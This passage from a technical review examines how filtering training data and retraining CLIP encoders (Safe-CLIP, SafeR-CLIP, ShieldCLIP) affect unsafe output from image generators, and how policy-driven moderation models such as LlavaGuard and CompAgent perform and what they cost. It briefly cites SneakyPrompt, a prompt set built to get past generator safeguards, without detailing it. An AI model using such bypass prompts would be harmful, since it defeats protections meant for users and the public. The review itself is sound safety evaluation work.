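These comparisons, like the counts of hateful captions in the two datasets, do not isolate the effect of dataset size, because LAION also changed its caption-match threshold. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs from their pool of 100 billion. Models trained on each, with the same total number of examples, showed no consistent change in gender bias and labelled between 83 and 88 percent of random pictures "male". Wang and colleagues did not run the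 same test for racist labels, so the effect of size on those remains open.

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* compared bias in 131 existing models. Its bias score measures, in standard deviations, how much closer one group's embeddings lie to pleasant words or pictures than another group's do. The baseline was models trained on CC12M, whose makers replaced names with a generic word for a person. Scores were higher than this baseline by 0.61 for models trained on datasets selected with Fang and colleagues' method, 0.36 for those trained on DataComp's datasets and 0.33 for those trained on LAION's. Dataset size made no significant difference.

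This is weaker evidence that filtering for accuracy amplifies bias than the paper claims, because nobody retrained a model with only the filter changed. The score also combines tests about race, gender and age with harmless tests of whether a model associates pleasantness more with flowers than with insects, and more with musical instruments than with weapons. More accurate models show stronger associations on the harmless tests, so part of the higher score may mean only that carefully filtered data teaches a model those associations better.

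### Stable Diffusion 2 and other released generators

Stability AI cleaned the training data for Stable Diffusion 2 with LAION's NSFW detector, but comparing that model with version 1 is not a controlled test of the filter. Stability AI also changed the text encoder, and it did not release an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. If version 2 produces fewer explicit pictures than version 1, as we would expect from the GLIDE experiment, we can't attribute the whole difference to the filter.

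The same problem affects any comparison of released models. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) ran one set of prompts through 17 openly available generators released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe pictures rose by about 6 percentage points per year of release. Nudity stayed flat while self-harm increased, which would fit developers filtering sexual content and little else. But newer generators also make more realistic pictures, which alone can raise the measured rate.

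### A controlled test of unsafe training data

Friedrich and colleagues therefore trained their own generator repeatedly, changing only the data. They started with 7.94 million pictures made by other generators. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model for detecting unsafe images, flagged 1.2 percent of them. The researchers removed all the flagged pictures for one training set and duplicated them to reach higher shares in others. They then gave each model 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 designed to produce unsafe pictures, and used LlavaGuard to judge the results:

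| Unsafe share of training data | Unsafe output, all prompts | Harmless prompts | Unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5.0% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

More unsafe training data led to more unsafe pictures, but only with prompts for unsafe content. Three other safety classifiers, including Stable Diffusion's checker, gave different totals but showed the same trend, so the result does not depend on using LlavaGuard to both filter the training data and classify the generated pictures.

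The model trained on the original dataset, in which 1.2 percent of the pictures were unsafe, produced 20.6 percent unsafe output. The model trained on no flagged pictures still produced 16.6 percent, so removing them cut unsafe output by 4 percentage points, or about a fifth. The paper calls the increase from 1.2 to 20.6 percent a 17-fold amplification, which is misleading because most of the unsafe output appeared even without the flagged pictures.

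The share of unsafe pictures in the training data mattered more than their number. Putting the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a dataset of 1 million instead of 7.94 million raised unsafe output from 20.6 to 26.2 percent. The model also saw each unsafe picture more often in the smaller dataset. To rule out this repetition as the cause, the researchers doubled the length of another training run without changing the data, and the unsafe rate rose only from 18.4 to 18.8 percent.

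A stricter filter helped only a little. Keeping only the pictures that all four classifiers labeled safe reduced unsafe output from 16.6 to 13.6 percent. When the researchers instead trained on 1.5 million real web images that LlavaGuard had labeled safe, unsafe output rose to 23.1 percent, higher than with the unfiltered synthetic pictures. They conclude that a generator can combine harmless things it has learned into an unsafe picture. For example, a model trained on pictures of knives, people and red paint may be able to depict a stabbing without having been trained on a photograph of one.

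Filtering had the clearest effect on sexual content and nudity. Hate and self-harm showed no significant relation to the unsafe share of the data. This favours LAION's detector, which covers only sexual content, where removing examples seems to work best. Adding a filter for hateful pictures, such as Q16, might therefore change a generator's behaviour much less.

The researchers found that filtering caused no loss of quality, as measured by realism, the match between picture and prompt, and a model's estimate of human preference. None of these measures would reveal that women had disappeared from pictures of chief executives, so the experiment does not contradict OpenAI's. LlavaGuard may remove images of men and women at more equal rates than OpenAI's classifiers did, but that would need a separate test.

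The benefit of filtering also shrank when training continued. Friedrich and colleagues trained every model further on a small collection of attractive pictures, all of which the four classifiers labeled safe. Unsafe output from the model trained on the cleanest data rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent. That was still lower than for the model trained on 9.6 percent unsafe data, but by 6.9 points instead of 9.8. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) found that removing pictures of children from training data makes a model less general and gives limited protection against misuse, and none once the model's weights are public.

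## Experiments with retrained encoders and larger moderation models

A generator trained on filtered data can still produce unsafe pictures, and the filters themselves make mistakes. Some researchers have responded by retraining CLIP so that it treats an unsafe picture or sentence like a similar harmless one. Others have replaced similarity scores with a vision-language model that receives the picture and a written policy.

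### Safe-CLIP and its training data

Safe-CLIP (2024) is a retrained version of CLIP. Its training set, ViSU, has about 169,000 groups of four items: a photograph from COCO, its caption, a language model's unsafe rewriting of that caption, and a picture generated from the rewriting. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeR-CLIP*, describe how the training works. It starts from the ordinary CLIP and keeps an unchanged copy as a reference. One part of the loss pulls each unsafe picture towards its safe counterpart:

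$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(V(v_i^*),V_0(v_i)\big)$$

Here v* is the unsafe picture, v is the safe photograph, V is the image encoder in training and V₀ is the reference copy. A second part uses CLIP's original matching loss but treats the unsafe picture and the safe caption as the true pair. Unsafe captions get the same treatment. Further terms keep the embeddings of safe pictures and captions close to those the reference copy produces.

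A generator can use the retrained text encoder in place of the original. A prompt about a stabbing should then produce an embedding close to that of a peaceful scene.

### What the retraining costs

Yousaf and colleagues found that Safe-CLIP had lost much of CLIP's ability to recognise ordinary objects. They blame the training pairs and the matching loss. The training dataset, ViSU, pairs "A deadly looking gun on a table next to a child" with a caption about a cake next to some fruit, although a caption about a child at a table would be much closer in meaning. If the closer caption is in the same batch, the matching loss treats it as a wrong match and pushes it away.

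Their own model, SafeR-CLIP, pairs each unsafe caption with the safe caption whose CLIP embedding is most similar. It also replaces the matching loss with a comparison of two captions:

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\Big(1+e^{\cos(v_i^*,\,t_i^*)-\cos(v_i^*,\,\hat t_i)}\Big)$$

The letters stand for embeddings, with t* for the unsafe caption and t̂ for the chosen safe one. If an unsafe picture scores 0.30 with its unsafe caption and 0.10 with the safe one, it adds 0.80 to the sum. Swapping the two scores reduces the amount to 0.60. Other captions in the batch don't affect it. Training begins with the pairs whose captions are most alike and adds harder ones later.

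Yousaf and colleagues retrained Safe-CLIP under the same conditions for comparison, and trained another model on the safe pairs alone:

| Model | Accuracy on 11 classification tests | Unsafe caption finds its safe picture, ViSU | Same, NSFWCaps | Unsafe pictures from Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.3% | 2.8% | 3.8% | 37.1% |
| Trained further on safe pairs only | 67.3% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 34.4% |
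| Safe-CLIP | 52.2% | 14.5% | 35.4% | 16.1% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.2% | 27.9% | 79.5% | 16.0% |

Safe-CLIP lost 22 points of accuracy and SafeR-CLIP lost 14. The model trained only on safe pairs lost 7 points, so about half of SafeR-CLIP's loss may come from further training on a narrow dataset rather than from moving the embeddings of unsafe content.

The last column uses I2P, a set of about 4,700 prompts that tend to produce unsafe pictures. On these prompts, SafeR-CLIP made the generator no safer than Safe-CLIP did. Its largest gain is on NSFWCaps, which Yousaf and colleagues built by slightly editing safe captions to make them unsafe, then keeping the most similar pairs. The nearest safe caption is therefore usually the right answer, which favors SafeR-CLIP because it was trained to move towards that caption.

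### ShieldCLIP's separate labels

In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) point out a different problem with ViSU, which is that it labels everything generated as unsafe. A caption about fraud may produce a picture of an ordinary office, and training then moves the embedding of that harmless picture needlessly.

Their dataset, ViSUv2, has 195,000 groups of four and labels the generated caption and picture separately. Both are unsafe in 52.3 percent of the groups. In 30.5 percent only the caption is unsafe, in 8.4 percent only the picture is, and in 8.8 percent neither is. ShieldCLIP's loss depends on these labels:

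- It keeps a safe item close to its original embedding.
- It moves an unsafe item towards its safe counterpart.
- If only one item is unsafe, it also pulls that item towards the safe one, which it leaves alone.
- If both are unsafe, it keeps them matched to each other as they move.

On I2P, replacing Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder with ShieldCLIP reduced the share of unsafe images from 38.1 to 3.5 percent, while Safe-CLIP reduced it to 21.8 percent. Poppi and colleagues also trained each model on the other's data. The share was 8.1 percent for Safe-CLIP trained on ShieldCLIP's data and 7.4 percent for ShieldCLIP trained on Safe-CLIP's data. Better data and the new loss each account for a large improvement.

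ShieldCLIP also seems to lose less ordinary ability. Its average accuracy on six classification tests is 78.6 percent, compared with 80.2 for the original CLIP, 77.1 for SafeR-CLIP and 73.4 for Safe-CLIP. Accuracy on photographs of food fell much more than the average, from 88.1 to 79.5 percent. The average also depends heavily on the choice of tests, since SafeR-CLIP lost only 3 points on these six but 14 on the other team's eleven.

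Generated pictures became somewhat less realistic. Stable Diffusion's FID, a measure of how much a set of generated pictures differs from real photographs, rose from 14.7 to 17.8. Poppi and colleagues could adjust the balance between safety and realism by changing the weights in the loss. Across the settings they tried, the share of unsafe captions that retrieved a harmful picture fell from 18.9 to 1.5 percent while FID rose from 15.1 to 19.6.

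The two papers report conflicting results for SafeR-CLIP. When the query was an explicit photograph from the NudeNet collection, Yousaf and colleagues found that SafeR-CLIP retrieved an unsafe caption 10.7 percent of the time, compared with 94.1 percent for the original CLIP. Poppi and colleagues report 70.3 percent for SafeR-CLIP and 65.6 percent for CLIP. Each team seems to have taken its unsafe captions from the collection its own model was trained on. This may explain much of the difference, because a model can learn to avoid one collection's style of unsafe caption without learning to avoid unsafe captions in general.

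The retrained encoders are meant for generators, search tools and captioning systems. None of them fixes the filters described earlier, which need an encoder that separates unsafe pictures from safe ones. If Stable Diffusion's safety checker used ShieldCLIP to embed finished pictures, a nude would get an embedding close to that of a clothed person, and the checker would probably pass it. A caption-match filter would have a similar problem, because ShieldCLIP's training keeps explicit pictures matched with their explicit captions.

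### Q16 and NudeNet as both teachers and judges

Poppi and colleagues labelled the pictures in ViSUv2 with the usual combination of Q16 and NudeNet, then used the same filters to measure how many unsafe pictures ShieldCLIP let through. If both filters miss a certain kind of violent picture, they label it safe in ViSUv2, ShieldCLIP learns to preserve it, and the final test counts it as harmless.

People who checked a sample of 1,000 generated pairs agreed with 81 percent of the image labels. At that rate, they would not agree with the labels on about 37,000 images in the whole dataset.

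To find out whether their result depended on the judge, Poppi and colleagues repeated the tests with LlavaGuard, the vision-language model that Friedrich and colleagues used in their training experiments. These are the shares of unsafe pictures on I2P with Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Text encoder | Judged by Q16 and NudeNet | Judged by LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 38.1% | 24.8% |
| Safe-CLIP | 21.8% | 11.5% |
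| SafeR-CLIP | 16.8% | 8.7% |
| DES | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| ShieldCLIP | 3.5% | 1.8% |

The methods rank in the same order with both judges, and ShieldCLIP's reduction is similar (91 and 93 percent). Its advantage over DES, an earlier method that retrains only the text encoder, is small in both columns.

The judges' results differ much more for particular kinds of content. With the original encoder, Q16 and NudeNet flagged 40.5 percent of the pictures from hate-related prompts and 24.1 percent of those from sexual ones, while LlavaGuard flagged 16.1 and 44.7 percent. The choice of judge can also change which method looks better. On SneakyPrompt, a set of prompts written to get past safeguards, Safe-CLIP did slightly better than SafeR-CLIP according to Q16 and NudeNet (11.7 against 12.7 percent unsafe) but much worse according to LlavaGuard (12.2 against 4.4 percent).

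LlavaGuard was not used to label ViSUv2, but it isn't entirely independent of Q16. Schramowski and Kersting helped to develop both, so the two may share some assumptions about what counts as unsafe. A test with human judges is therefore useful. Twenty people made 1,200 comparisons between ShieldCLIP's pictures and those of three other methods, without knowing which method had produced each picture. With ties split equally, they preferred ShieldCLIP on safety in 88 to 90 percent of cases. The test did not include DES, ShieldCLIP's closest rival.

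The evaluation of SafeR-CLIP has the same circularity. Yousaf and colleagues used Q16 and NudeNet both to choose the unsafe pictures in NSFWCaps and to evaluate the pictures their generator made. But a classifier's errors can also make a method look less effective than it is. In *Decoupled Safety Control*, Q16 measured a smaller improvement than people did.

### What a written policy can express

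A vision-language model can take a written policy as input along with the image. *LlavaGuard* (2024) describes a model trained to do this. It returns a rating, the category of the relevant rule and a short explanation. When the researchers changed the policy, its rating could change from unsafe to safe. The general-purpose model it was trained from did not adjust its answers to the policy, so the ability to follow a policy came from the extra training, at least with that model.

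*CompAgent* (Ghosh, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a LlavaGuard policy with nine categories, most of which list both what an image should not contain and what it can. The policy forbids illegal weapons shown with intent to promote violence, but allows weapons in a legal and safe setting. It also allows artistic nudity without visible genitals, and educational material about discrimination. Stable Diffusion's concept list cannot express such exceptions.

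A policy can also cover a broad group without listing every member. *REVISION* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds and replaces unacceptable parts of a generated picture. Its instructions can refer to famous people in general, whereas a concept list would need an entry for each one.

Exceptions create new disputes. One of the test pictures in *CompAgent* shows a sign reading "Colored waiting room". Human annotators labelled it unsafe, but CompAgent applied the exception for educational material and passed it as historical documentation. The picture looks the same whether someone posts it in a history lesson or as a taunt, so a moderator would need to know where it appeared.

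### How much depends on the wording

In the UnsafeBench tests, GPT-4V's overall F1 score was 0.61, 0.68 or 0.71 depending on which of three prompts the researchers used. The combination of Q16 and NudeNet scored 0.665, so the choice of prompt determined whether GPT-4V did better or worse than that combination. A majority vote over the three prompts scored 0.709, no better than the best single prompt.

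CompAgent, a more elaborate system, uses one language model to read the policy and choose which tools to run, such as an object detector, a text reader or LlavaGuard itself. A second language model then makes the decision from the picture and the tools' results. Ghosh and colleagues tested CompAgent on five versions of the LlavaGuard policy, and its accuracy ranged from 87.2 to 98.5 percent. They attribute the differences to how clearly the versions were written, but each version had its own set of pictures, and some sets may have been easier.

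They also compared several systems on two collections. The first row below is again an imaginary program that flags every picture:

| System | F1 on LlavaGuard's test set | F1 on part of UnsafeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| LlavaGuard | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| CompAgent | 0.93 | 0.76 |

Claude Opus 4 and Llama 4 Maverick, two general-purpose models from 2025, received the policy but no special training. Claude Opus 4 scored low because it flagged only 22 percent of the unsafe pictures in UnsafeBench, although 88 percent of its flags were correct.

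LlavaGuard scored 0.91 on its own test set. On UnsafeBench, it scored 0.63 with its own policy and 0.66 with UnsafeBench's rules, so giving it the right rules recovered very little of the loss. Much like the CLIP-based filters, it had learned one dataset's definition of unsafe images, which the new rules did not replace.

CompAgent has the best results in the table, but its design looks fragile. Without its image-summarising tool, its F1 on LlavaGuard's test set fell from 0.93 to 0.68, even though it could still use LlavaGuard, which scores 0.91 on that set by itself.

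Some models also decline to answer. Singh and colleagues gave three models the same instructions and 800 generated pictures. GPT-4o refused 41 of them, 40 of which were meant to show public figures. They counted each refusal as a missed detection, while UnsafeBench counted refusals as a verdict of "unsafe". Refusals would therefore lower a model's recall in Singh and colleagues' study but raise it in UnsafeBench.

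### What a billion images would take

In 2024, classifying 1,000 images with GPT-4V for UnsafeBench cost about $20 and took 50 minutes. At that price, a billion images would have cost about $20 million.

Singh and colleagues give more recent times, though no prices. Gemini 3.5 Flash took a median of 7.2 seconds per image and GPT-4o took 8.2, mostly because of the exchange with the companies' servers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller open model, took 1.6 seconds on a single H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips. For a billion images, that comes to

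$$\frac{10^9\times 1.6\ \text{seconds}}{3600}\approx 444{,}000\ \text{GPU-hours}$$

A thousand such chips would need about 18.5 days, at a cost of about $444,000 for every dollar of hourly rent per chip. These figures are probably too high, because the model handled one image at a time and processing images in batches would be faster. The model also had to write out the location of each problem and suggest a replacement, while a dataset filter needs only a yes or no.

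A CLIP-based detector needs much less compute than a larger moderation model because the dataset builder has usually computed the embeddings already for caption matching. A linear probe on ViT-L/14 embeddings then needs only 768 multiplications per picture. Changing the cut-off takes almost no compute once the scores are stored. Written policies are attractive because they are flexible, but changing one means running the larger model on every picture again, which takes a lot of compute at this scale.

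Dataset builders can run a fast filter first, then use the Qwen model to check only the pictures it flagged. If the filter flagged 3 percent of a billion pictures, the second check would take about 13,000 GPU-hours. This could keep many harmless pictures from being removed, but it would not find the unsafe ones that the first filter had missed.

The larger models are more practical for user uploads. Processing a million uploads at the same speed would take 444 GPU-hours, slightly less than the 476 hours that moderators needed to review Q16's flags in the earlier example, but the platform would still need people to review the larger model's mistakes.

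### Groups of people in the newer tests

None of the results above compares error rates between men and women, or across ages or skin colours, so they don't show whether the newer models share the biases that Leu and colleagues found in older NSFW classifiers.

ShieldCLIP could inherit such a bias through its training labels. If Q16 or NudeNet wrongly flagged more of the harmless generated pictures of women than of men, training would misplace more of the women's embeddings. The real photographs in ViSUv2 offer some protection because the dataset treats them all as safe.

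The list of 578 harmful concepts used to create ViSUv2 is another reason to test for this. Poppi and colleagues took the list from an earlier dataset. The group they named "discrimination" contains "homophobia" and "transphobia", but also "LGBTQ+ individuals", so it lists people among the harms. A language model used these concepts to rewrite ordinary captions, then labelled the results as safe or unsafe. If it labelled captions unsafe merely for mentioning gay or transgender people, ShieldCLIP would have learned to move such captions towards ones that don't mention them. A simple test would compare how reliably ShieldCLIP matches accurate captions to wedding photographs of two women and to those of a woman and a man.
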